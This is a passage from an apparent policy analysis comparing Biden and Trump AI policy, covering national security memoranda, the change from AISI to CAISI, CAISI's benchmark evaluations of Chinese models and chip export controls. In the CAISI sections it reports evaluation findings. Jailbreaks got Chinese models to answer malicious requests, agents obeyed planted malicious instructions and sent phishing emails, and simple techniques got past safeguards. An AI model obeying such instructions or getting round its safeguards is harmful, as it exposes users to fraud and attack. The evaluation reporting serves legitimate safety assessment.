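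Biden's October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI (NSM-25) is the closest thing to a test of whether Trump would keep a Biden document about rivalry. The memorandum told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt the best AI faster, warning that the United States could otherwise lose ground to strategic competitors. It also told agencies to help protect American AI companies from foreign spies. For safety, it made AISI the main contact for companies that wanted the government to test their models, and a companion framework forbade some uses of AI and required extra checks on others.

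Executive Order 14110 had called for NSM-25, so the review that Trump ordered in January 2025 covered it. The memorandum remained in force for more than sixteen months of his presidency, until he signed a replacement on 5 June 2026. Section 3(f) of the replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 and its associated guidance.

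The official reasons for replacing the old memorandum were about bureaucracy and suppliers. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) called it outdated and blamed it for "ideological mandates" and for leaving the military dependent on single vendors. Under the new memorandum, agencies must use several suppliers and ensure that no company can switch off or alter an AI system that soldiers rely on. They must also end contracts, where the law allows, with firms that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant waivers of up to a year.

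Trump's memorandum kept the argument from rivalry almost intact. It says that competitors kept building military AI while American bureaucracy slowed adoption, and it promises a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries. It orders intelligence agencies to prioritize studying foreign AI and offers companies help against "distillation attacks", in which someone trains a model on the answers of a better one. Biden's memorandum had also called for fast adoption, good intelligence and protection from spies.

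Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. This is right about the emphasis but slightly unfair to Biden's version, which also treated slow adoption as a danger. The biggest difference is in the limits on use. EPIC, a privacy group, notes that NSM-25 stressed human rights, civil rights and privacy, while its successor promises to respect constitutional rights but gives agencies little guidance on how to do so. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) also reports that Trump revoked some Biden-era restrictions.

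Trump's memorandum never uses the word "safety", but it calls for engineering work that many AI safety researchers would recognise as their job. It requires AI systems in national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines each of these words. Controllability, for instance, means being able to monitor a system and correct it. Agencies must prioritise research on these properties and submit standard testing methods.

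The rivalry goal outlasted Biden's memorandum. This mildly supports a structural explanation, since nobody was following Biden's text any longer. But Trump had wanted military superiority long before 2026, and would probably have ordered something similar even if Biden had never written a memorandum.

### The data center order

Biden signed his order on AI infrastructure on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. It required the Defense and Energy Departments to find federal sites that private companies could lease for very large data centers. The companies had to pay for construction and supply enough clean power to match their data centers' use.

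Trump at first left Biden's order on data centers in place. In June 2025, FedScoop listed the use of federal land for data centers among the policies he had carried over. On 23 July 2025 he revoked the order in a new one that sped up permits and directed departments to keep offering federal sites. The new order dropped Biden's clean power requirement and favoured sources that can run at any hour, such as gas, coal and nuclear plants.

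The data center policy continued, but the conditions attached to it changed along party lines. Both presidents wanted the data centers in the United States but disagreed about what should power them. One would expect this if they agreed about AI but not about climate. Pressure from China could also explain it, if officials kept what they thought the race required and fought over the rest.

### From AISI to CAISI

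The Commerce Department announced AISI in November 2023, during Britain's Bletchley Park summit, and placed it within NIST. AISI was never a regulator, and its first announced tasks were to develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, find ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and give researchers places to test for new risks.

AISI could not order companies to cooperate, so it depended on voluntary agreements. In August 2024, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. AISI and its British counterpart then tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published the results that November and December.

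National security became a larger part of the institute's work in the last months of the Biden administration. Under the October 2024 memorandum, the institute had to test whether at least two advanced models could help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons, and whether they could carry out harmful acts on their own. In November, it set up a task force with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security Departments, among others. Officials could now defend the institute to Republicans as a security laboratory.

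Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the institute's new name, CAISI, on 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that national security had long served as a pretext for censorship and regulation, though the statement lists the institute's duties in much calmer language.

| Duty | AISI under Biden | CAISI from June 2025 |
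|---|---|---|
| Contact with companies | Main government contact for testing models | Main government contact for testing and joint research |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Dangers to test for | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, harmful acts by AI acting alone | "Demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
| Guidance | Standards for safety and security, and for authenticating AI-generated content | Security guidelines and voluntary industry standards |
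| Foreign models | No specific duty | Compare them with American models, track their spread, look for backdoors and foreign influence |
| Work abroad | Lead a network of national AI safety institutes | Resist "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign rules and secure American dominance of standards |

The items in the upper half of the table changed very little. The emphasis on "demonstrable" risks may have been a polite way to set aside worries about AI escaping human control, though the words "such as" still allow for them. The main additions are in the last two rows, where an adversary's models became a subject of research and foreign regulation became something to guard against.

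### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI acted quickly on the first of those additions. Under the Action Plan, it was to study leading Chinese models and check them for censorship and Communist Party talking points. By September 2026, it had published at least six evaluations of Chinese models. All of these models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them on their own computers.

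| Date | Model and developer | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (DeepSeek) | Behind the best American models on nearly every benchmark |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | The most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind leading American ones |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | About eight months behind the frontier |
| 8 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Similar overall to an American model from six months earlier |
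| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Better than GLM-5.2 at cyberattacks, well below the best American models |
| 17 September 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | The most capable open-weight model so far at cyberattacks |

For the first of these reports, CAISI compared the three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found that the best American model solved over 20 percent more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The differences in security were much larger. With a common jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its rules), DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions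 planted in their work, and in simulations they sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

Lutnick said of these results that "American AI dominates". The evaluators also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. CAISI refined this measure for Kimi K2 Thinking and found that the model agreed with about 26 percent of party talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7 percent in English. This kind of test fits the rivalry framing far better than the safety framing, because it covers only one government's propaganda and has little to do with weapons or accidents.

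The later reports are more technical. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used a statistical method that psychologists developed for school exams, item response theory. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task depends only on the gap between them:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of solving the task is one half. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the test results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If DeepSeek V4 would solve a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time.

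The eight-month figure comes from finding when American models reached DeepSeek V4's score. That score is an average of five very different subject areas, which CAISI weighted equally. On one set of school competition mathematics problems, V4 got 97 percent and GPT-5.5 got 100. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 got 44 percent and GPT-5.5 got 78, and on hacking puzzles they got 32 and 71. A different weighting would have produced a different number of months.

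DeepSeek's own tests put V4 close to American models that were only two months old. CAISI attributes the difference from its own results partly to benchmarks that DeepSeek did not report, including private ones that no developer could have trained on. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, which is a good safeguard against choosing tests to make China look bad. It also published cost results that favored DeepSeek. In 2025 it had found that a comparable American model cost 35 percent less to use than DeepSeek's best, but in 2026 DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than its closest American match on five of seven benchmarks.

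CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also reports mixed results. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent on a benchmark that asks models to build working attacks on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, compared with 41 percent for GPT-5.5 and 57 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Publicly known hijacking attacks never succeeded against GLM-5.2, a great improvement on DeepSeek's record the year before. The model refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused when evaluators had it build attacks step by step without stating a malicious purpose.

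The safeguards comparison is hard to interpret because CAISI tested American and Chinese models under different conditions. For the security and safeguards tests, it used American models as the public gets them, with their companies' extra filters switched on. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai or DeepSeek may add to their online services. CAISI acknowledges that tests of those services might give different results. The comparison is still reasonable for assessing the risk from criminals, who can also download the Chinese models without those filters, but it is less reasonable for judging whether Chinese companies take safety seriously.

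UK AISI, the British institute, offers some check on the results. It put GLM-5.2's hacking ability four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models from most of 2025. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether the model could break into a simulated company network through a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and finished the chain in one of ten attempts. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. The simulation had no defenders and a deliberate way in, so real networks should be harder to break into.

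The British government had no part in the American Action Plan, and its institute got much the same result for GLM-5.2, so the measurements are probably sound, whatever the motive for making them. Politics instead affects the choice of what to measure.

### Was CAISI a new label or a new set of priorities?

FedScoop judged in June 2025 that the institute's primary role was "more or less the same". A month later, Carvao (2025), writing from Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a pivot from a vision of AI governance that stressed long-term risk and public accountability to one that put innovation, speed and global competitiveness first. Both wrote before CAISI had published an evaluation of a Chinese model, so their claims were partly forecasts.

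FedScoop's reading has held up well on the institute's relations with American companies. In its July 2026 capability tests, CAISI used versions of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview with their outer layer of safeguards switched off. The public can't get these versions, and Anthropic had released Mythos Preview only to selected cybersecurity defenders, so the companies must have kept giving the institute special access, as they had under Biden. The joint work with Britain also continued, even though both countries' institutes had by then removed "safety" from their names.

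Carvao's reading fits the published evaluations better. AISI's two best-known evaluations tested whether American models were dangerous. CAISI's six evaluations of Chinese models include American ones mainly for comparison, and four of the six measure how far China is behind in general ability, as one would in a race. Over time, however, the reports moved back towards assessing danger. The GLM-5.2 assessment has chapters on hacking, hijacking and safeguards but none on censorship, and the Kimi K3 report is entirely about cyberattacks.

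On balance, the job stayed much the same, but its most visible subject changed from American products to Chinese ones. Carvao was right that the priorities had shifted, but long-term risk and competitiveness turned out to be less separate in practice than he suggested, since testing whether a Chinese model can break into a bank serves both.

The GLM-5.3 evaluation shows how easily such a test can be used to support either framing. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported for Anthropic that the model could build complete cyberattacks by itself, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. They presented this chiefly as a misuse problem, and noted that defenders could benefit from the same abilities. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its comparison with its own safer products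 should be read with some caution, but CAISI had independently ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyberattacks.

Two months later, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party included CAISI's finding in a report on Chinese AI in the American economy. The finding came from a hacking test that CAISI might have run on any country's model, but the committees used it to argue for beating China. In their foreword, they compare Chinese models to Huawei's telecommunications equipment, which Congress later paid billions of dollars to remove, and describe Beijing as using "stolen intelligence" to catch up. Their recommendations begin with building an American alternative.

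The imitation explanation does not easily account for CAISI's survival, because Biden had added the institute and Trump could have closed it as easily as he revoked the order. Domestic structure explains it better, since the companies wanted a single federal contact, NIST already employed the experts, and the institute never needed Biden's order to exist. The institute might still have been at greater risk without a new task, but the duty to examine Chinese models gave a Republican administration its own reason to fund it.

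### How safety oversight came back in 2026

Trump's approach to American developers began to change in the spring of 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that let the government examine the most advanced models for national security risks before release.

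Newsday reported that Trump had postponed an earlier signing by less than two weeks because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological advantage. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that the objection about the race with China had surprised White House staff, who had believed that David Sacks, the investor Trump had appointed AI and crypto czar, supported the order. Sacks wrote publicly that week that unnecessary regulation was the biggest threat to American innovation.

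Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the final order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to a model before its release, down from 90 in earlier drafts. Participation is voluntary, whereas Biden's order made reporting compulsory but gave officials no set period to examine a model before its release.

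The process was also secret. In a letter of 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocates asked Trump to publish the framework behind the June order. They supported the aim of safe AI but objected to a confidential arrangement that gives the government priority access to new systems. Outsiders therefore had little chance to judge how strict the reviews were.

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

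The accord had no deadlines at first. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on some in early December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team that monitors the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies' deadlines are not legally binding.

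The content of these commitments fits the safety framing. Biden's officials might have asked for a team to monitor model safety, and in 2023 they did obtain voluntary promises of testing from leading companies. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds a commercial reason, reporting that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed at the White House that the public needed to be confident that the technology works as intended. It also reports that the White House was considering making the accord binding.

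Rivalry with China had more influence on the form the policy took. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The fear of losing an edge had already delayed the June order, and it may also explain why the review period shrank to 30 days. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force that set the December dates, which suggests the White House saw model safety at least partly as a security matter.

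The danger from AI models seems to have justified the new oversight, while the race with China justified keeping it voluntary and quick. The evidence that danger prompted the oversight is mostly timing. The June order came after an American company's model made a leap in hacking ability, and before any Chinese model was known to match it. By the time of the accord, a Chinese model was close, so officials worried about foreign attackers and officials worried about the technology itself could support the same audits.

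This partial return also complicates the comparison between the two framings. After January 2025, the safety framing looked partisan, since Democrats had used it and Republicans dropped it. Eighteen months later, a Republican president who had revoked Biden's reporting duty on his first day was asking companies to let the government see their models before release. His views on regulation had not changed, as far as anyone could tell, but the models had become much better at breaking into computers. This growing danger could be a structural cause of safety policy, though it took a while to overcome the Trump team's dislike of the word "safety".

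## How speeches and strategies describe the race and name China

Biden and Trump both justified much of their AI policy by the need for American leadership. They differed more on who might cause America to lose that leadership, and on whether rules for AI developers help or hurt. These differences appear in Biden's 2023 order, 2024 memorandum and farewell address, Vance's speech in Paris four weeks after that address, and the Action Plan of July 2025.

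| Text | Who is the rival? | What does winning mean? | What about safety? | What should the government do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order and memorandum, 2023–24 | Strategic competitors | Leading in AI that is safe and trustworthy | Part of the goal | Test models, require reports, adopt AI faster |
| Biden's farewell address, January 2025 | China, by name | America leads the development of AI | AI needs safeguards | Confront concentrated wealth and power |
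| Vance in Paris, February 2025 | Unnamed authoritarian regimes | American AI is the world's "gold standard" | Not the subject | Regulate less, build in America |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | Mostly unnamed "adversaries" | "Global dominance" | Mostly a matter of security and reliability | Cut rules, build, export to allies, deny chips to adversaries |

### Biden's case for leading in trustworthy AI

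The titles of Biden's two main AI documents summarize much of his argument. His October 2023 order was about the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI. The title of his October 2024 memorandum begins with advancing American leadership in AI and ends with fostering AI's safety, security and trustworthiness. The memorandum's first objective combines the two, calling on the United States to lead the world in developing AI with those qualities. On paper at least, Biden treated testing models as part of leading.

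The memorandum warned about strategic competitors, but Biden was blunter in his farewell address, saying that America, not China, must lead the world in developing AI. Only 128 of the speech's roughly 2,370 words are about AI, according to the transcript in Rev's *Joe Biden's Farewell Address*. In seven sentences, he called AI perhaps the most consequential technology of all time, hoped it would help to end cancer, warned that it needed safeguards and said that it had to be "good for all humankind". The line about China came two sentences later.

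In between, he connected safety to rivalry by saying that in the age of AI it was more important than ever that the people govern, and that America should lead "as the land of liberty". He seems to have meant that AI gives a lot of power to whoever controls it, so a free country should be the one to develop it. On that view, a Chinese lead would itself be a kind of safety problem. This makes the safety and rivalry framings less opposed than they look in a table, but it doesn't help in deciding what to do when American companies take the risks.

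Biden was also worried about those companies. Just before he turned to AI, he recalled President Dwight Eisenhower's warning about the military-industrial complex and added his own about a "tech industrial complex". He wanted to hold social media platforms accountable, but he didn't ask for any law on AI. His list of reforms covered taxes, campaign money, the Supreme Court, stock trading by members of Congress and presidential immunity.

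Biden mentioned China only one other time in the speech, in a list of achievements, when he said the United States had "pulled ahead" in its competition with China. In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden and Secretary of State Antony Blinken* (2025), from the same week, he counted the lead in AI as a form of national power, alongside alliances, arms and the economy, and said America's adversaries and competitors had become weaker. So the White House was already treating AI as a measure of strength against other states before Trump returned to office.

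### Vance's speech in Paris

Emmanuel Macron and Narendra Modi hosted the Paris summit in February 2025, the third major international meeting on AI, according to Deseret News (2025). The first, at Bletchley Park, focused on safety. Vance said early in his Paris speech that he would talk about opportunity instead.

He then made four points, as transcribed in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025):

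1. American AI would remain the "gold standard" worldwide, and the United States would be the partner of choice for other countries and businesses.
2. Excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".
3. AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and nobody would turn American AI into a tool for "authoritarian censorship".
4. The administration would keep AI policy "pro-worker", because AI would make people more productive and would never replace them.

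Vance's first examples for the third point were European, though the point itself sounds like a warning about China. He complained that the European Union's Digital Services Act made American companies take down content and police "so-called misinformation", and that its privacy law, the GDPR, burdened small firms with endless legal costs. He said he had heard that some foreign governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that America would not accept that. His passage on energy was also about friendly countries, which he said were driving reliable power off their grids.

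Observers at the time took Vance's speech to be about Europe. The Los Angeles Times ran the headline *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025). The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, which admired the speech, called it a "full-throated rejection" of European-style regulation. Deseret News, citing Reuters, reported that Vance also refused to sign the summit's final statement.

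In the passage transcribed in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance said that "hostile foreign adversaries" had used AI to rewrite history, watch users and censor speech. He said that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armies and spy agencies, and that the administration would block such efforts "full stop". He warned other governments that working with such regimes could tie them to an "authoritarian master". He never named China. Most listeners probably thought of it, since American officials had long accused Beijing of the same things, but the description would also fit Russia.

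His best-known line, that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, likewise implies that someone will win without naming the other competitors.

The Paris speech is a rather poor example of the rivalry framing if that framing requires a contest mainly with China. Even Vance's historical comparison doesn't suggest a race. Adamson and Madhani (2025) report in *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’* that he likened AI to the steam engine, an invention that made many countries richer. His audience may explain a lot of this. Vance wanted allied governments to buy American AI and relax their rules on American firms, and a speech about beating China would probably have done little for either goal.

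### The Action Plan's race

Five months later, the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which opens with the sentence "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". It argues that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The introduction adds that the United States and its allies must win this race "just like we won the space race".

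The comparison with the space race is a bit awkward. That race had two contestants and, as Americans usually tell it, a finish line on the Moon, but the plan has no finish line. It refers to achieving dominance in one sentence and retaining it a few lines later, and it says that America already leads in data center construction, computing hardware and models. It aims to turn this advantage into an "enduring global alliance". A race that the leader has to keep running indefinitely is more like an arms race, or ordinary competition between firms, than the race to the Moon.

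The introduction doesn't name the opponent either, referring only to "competitors", but readers supplied the name. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, summarized the policy as keeping American supremacy "in the race with China". Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who signed the introduction as acting national security adviser, called winning the race "non-negotiable" in the announcement the White House (2025) published with the plan. Trump had sounded milder in January 2025, when he said that "China is a competitor and others are competitors", according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*.

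The plan names China in three places. It instructs CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship. It complains that America's energy capacity has hardly grown since the 1970s, while China has expanded its grid fast. It also says that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance in international bodies. The remark about the grid is close to a compliment, because the White House wants Americans to build power plants and data centers just as quickly.

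The plan's passages on export controls never name China, although China was the main target of the chip controls that Biden introduced in 2022. The plan recommends checking the location of advanced chips to make sure they are not in "countries of concern", closing gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment, and pressing allies to adopt the same rules. It always calls those it wants to keep out "adversaries", sometimes "foreign" and sometimes "strategic". It may use these general terms because they can cover several countries at once. They also leave a president free to make a deal with Beijing over chips without contradicting his own strategy.

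The plan uses the word "safety" only once, in "safety-critical", but gives the subject more attention than that suggests. It states that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". Engineers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes its behavior hard to predict. The plan therefore recommends a program at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, on interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its outputs), control, and robustness against attack. It also calls for better science of evaluation, places to test AI systems in realistic settings, and meetings at least twice a year where agencies and researchers can compare methods.

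The biosecurity rule proposed in the White House plan is stricter than anything the plan recommends for AI developers. It would require any institution that takes federal research money to get synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen both the genetic sequences and the customers. The plan recommends enforcing this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".

Many of the plan's reasons for this safety work come from the rivalry framing. It treats unpredictable models as a problem because the military can't rely on them. It calls for studying dangers in American models partly because they are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. Biosecurity is the clearest exception, because the threat there is anyone who might order the ingredients of a pathogen, and the plan calls for working with allies to get the safeguards adopted internationally.

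Some of Biden's vocabulary also appears in the plan with a different meaning. His farewell address paired "trustworthy" with "safe". The plan also calls for trustworthy AI, but the word comes at the end of a paragraph about ideological bias and "social engineering agendas". The plan uses "guardrails" once, for measures to keep adversaries from slipping their technology into American data centers.

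### What a word count adds

Selected quotations can mislead, so this section also counts words. The counts below include titles, headings, the quotation from Trump that opens the plan, and the main text, but exclude the table of contents and footnotes. "China" includes "Chinese", and "race" includes "raced". The safety words are "safe", "safety" and "safeguards" when they refer to AI, which excludes Biden's mention of a gun safety law. The adversary words count only when they refer to foreign states or their technology. The numbers in brackets are rates per 1,000 words, based on approximate document lengths.

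| | Biden's farewell address | Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 2,370 words | About 9,000 words |
| China | 2 (0.8) | 5 (0.6) |
| Race | 0 | 10 (1.1) |
| Foreign adversaries | 0 | 15 (1.7) |
| Safety of AI | 2 (0.8) | 1 (0.1) |

Biden's address names China slightly more often for its length than the Action Plan does (0.8 against 0.6), but the difference means very little because the address names China only twice. Vance's speech, at 2,364 words, doesn't name China at all. The count of race words is more informative, with ten in the plan and none in the address. So is the plan's use of "adversary" three times as often as "China".

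These rates also depend heavily on how much text one includes. Counting only the 128 words on AI in Biden's address raises his rate for China from 0.8 to 7.8 per 1,000 words, and his rate for safety to 15.6. The address was a televised farewell that also covered Gaza, Medicare and the Statue of Liberty, while the plan is a 25-page strategy paper on AI. Biden's 2024 memorandum would be a better match for the plan because it was also written for officials.

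A list of words also misses synonyms. Biden's "competition with China" expresses rivalry but adds nothing to the count of race words. The plan's passages on interpretability, evaluation, national security risks and biosecurity take up about a tenth of its length and contain no safety word. Vance's "hand-wringing about safety" would count as a mention of safety even though he was dismissing it. The counts are good evidence that the White House changed its vocabulary, but they don't reliably measure how much its concerns changed.

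### Two studies of official language

Researchers have used more careful methods on larger collections of text, though neither of the two most relevant studies compares Biden with Trump.

To map which terms occur close together in American, European and Chinese policy texts, Guo and Zhang had a computer program move a window of 15 terms through laws, executive orders and strategy papers. It recorded which terms fell into the same window. Each pair then received a score called normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures whether two terms occur together more often than chance would predict:

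NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) ÷ (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x, y)

P(x) is the share of windows that contain the term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 0 means the two terms occur together as often as chance predicts, and a score of 1 means they always occur together.

In the European texts, "safety" was closest to "health", which Guo and Zhang take as a sign that Europe treats AI as a product to certify. They think this difference from the American "robustness" and the Chinese "stability" would hinder cooperation even if all three governments wanted it, because there is no common standard for translating one kind of safety into another.

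The American result rests on very little text. "Safety" appears in 280 windows, "robustness" in 15, and both together in 14. The published score of 0.383 implies about 2,012 windows in total:

log₂[(14 × 2,012) ÷ (280 × 15)] ÷ log₂(2,012 ÷ 14) = 2.75 ÷ 7.17 = 0.383

Because the window moves forward one term at a time, a word that occurs only once will normally fall into exactly 15 windows. "Robustness" appears in 15, so it seems to occur once in the American texts, right next to "safety". "Reliability", the second-closest neighbour, also appears in just 15 windows. NPMI tends to give high scores to rare words that happen to have the right neighbour, so the claim that Washington sees safety as an engineering property may come largely from a single phrase.

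The American vocabulary in the study looks like Biden's. The most frequent American term is "automated system", which appears 209 times, and "discrimination" appears 49 times. The Action Plan contains neither. It does use "robustness" three times, so the American collection probably didn't include the plan, at least after the program had processed it. If so, the study describes how Biden's officials wrote about AI and covers little of what Trump's wrote.

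The list of 49 or so American terms has no word for China, racing or leadership. This could mean that Biden's rules for AI were mostly about rights and harms, and that he kept the rivalry for speeches and national security papers. It could also reflect which terms the researchers chose to track.

In *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) summarize their study of how people talked about DeepSeek in the months after it released R1. They compared American government documents, articles from the Chinese state news site Xinhuanet, and posts on Reddit and the Chinese discussion site Zhihu. All four sources discussed the Nvidia chips DeepSeek had used, which Nvidia had made less powerful so that it could legally sell them in China.

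| | Government or state media | Online public |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The chip is a chokepoint that leaks | The chip matters for Nvidia's share price |
| China | The chip shows that the American blockade failed | DeepSeek still depends on Nvidia's software |

Officials on both sides saw the chip as part of a contest between states, but many members of the public had other interests. Reddit users discussed Nvidia's shares, which lost nearly $600 billion in value on 27 January 2025. Engineers on Zhihu who cheered for DeepSeek pointed out that it depended on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. This is some evidence that the rivalry framing is more common among governments than among people who follow AI closely, although users of two websites don't fairly represent either country.

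Liu and Widder also propose a mechanism that could sustain the framing. Officials say there is a race to justify spending and restrictions, and the data centers and export controls that follow serve as proof that the race is real. Export controls led Nvidia to make weaker chips for China, the Chinese company DeepSeek did well with them, and American officials took its success as a reason for more controls. DeepSeek's R1 model also needed much less computing power than Americans had assumed. Although this might have been a reason to build fewer data centers, American officials concluded that they should build faster.

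Talk of a race could plausibly have caused the spending, partly because the opposite events could have supported the same policies. If DeepSeek had failed, officials could have said that the controls were working and should stay. But comparing texts can't show that the talk caused the spending, because officials who faced a real and close competitor would also have talked about a race and asked for more chips and more controls.

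If the loop exists, it causes continuity regardless of who is president. It would be a domestic structural cause, because it works through American budgets, rules and institutions, though events in China could trigger it. The study can't test whether the loop existed under Biden, because all of its texts date from after R1. It does observe that the question of who is winning persisted after that model. People in Washington asked it again after each major Chinese release, including Kimi K3 in July 2026.

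### How regulation became an obstacle

The official texts changed most on the rules for American companies. In Biden's documents, the government had to make AI safe and trustworthy to lead the world properly. In the Action Plan, the private sector "must be unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" to keep the lead. Six months after Biden had warned the country about the power of technology companies, the White House was warning about the people who wanted to regulate them. The plan describes Biden's actions on AI as "dangerous" and recommends that federal agencies consider a state's AI laws before giving that state money for AI.

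*Mutually Assured Deregulation* calls this way of thinking the "Regulation Sacrifice" and dates its spread to 2022, well before Trump returned to office. The argument assumes that a lead in AI lasts long enough to be useful, that regulation slows companies considerably, and that the security gained from going faster outweighs the danger from weaker oversight. The article disputes all three assumptions. Against the first, it notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months.

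That figure weakens the case for a lasting lead but doesn't settle it. Test scores bunch together as they approach the maximum, so a gap of two percent can hide a larger difference in ability. CAISI, using several harder tests, still put DeepSeek's best model about eight months behind in May 2026. The disagreement is over how much an eight-month lead matters. It may matter a lot to an official who expects AI to transform warfare within a year or two, and very little to one who expects China to catch up before the technology has much effect.

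The Action Plan doesn't argue for any of these assumptions at length. It comes closest to stating the second explicitly in its passages on "onerous" rules, but it doesn't estimate how much delay those rules had caused. This is understandable in a strategy paper, whose readers want instructions, but it means the plan assumes the link between racing and deregulating more than it establishes it.

The same White House plan also proposes regulations, including new export controls, enforceable screening of DNA orders, and a procurement rule that would limit government contracts to developers who keep their models free of "top-down ideological bias." The rules it treats as obstacles are mostly those that would hold AI companies responsible for harm to the American public. It presents rules that keep technology from adversaries, or that serve the administration's views on free speech, as part of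 winning the race.

Judged by their words alone, both administrations wanted the United States to lead and saw China as the rival, though Trump's officials often didn't name it. The role given to regulation changed within six months, while China remained the same competitor. Pressure from China might therefore explain why both administrations wanted to lead, but it can't by itself explain what either thought leading required. The texts would be much the same if the two presidents had simply agreed about American leadership and disagreed about regulation.

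## Chip export controls and chip sales to China

Export controls are better evidence than speeches of how far the framing of AI as a race with China guides policy, because stopping American companies from selling chips there costs them billions of dollars. Biden and Trump both kept the best American chips from China. They disagreed about the next-best chips, and Trump changed his policy on those more than once while still talking about winning the race.

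### How the controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs chip export controls under the Export Control Reform Act, which Trump signed in 2018. Its rules on AI chips combine a performance threshold, a licence system and a claim of US jurisdiction over goods made abroad.

Since October 2023, the main measure of a chip has been its "total processing performance":

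total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

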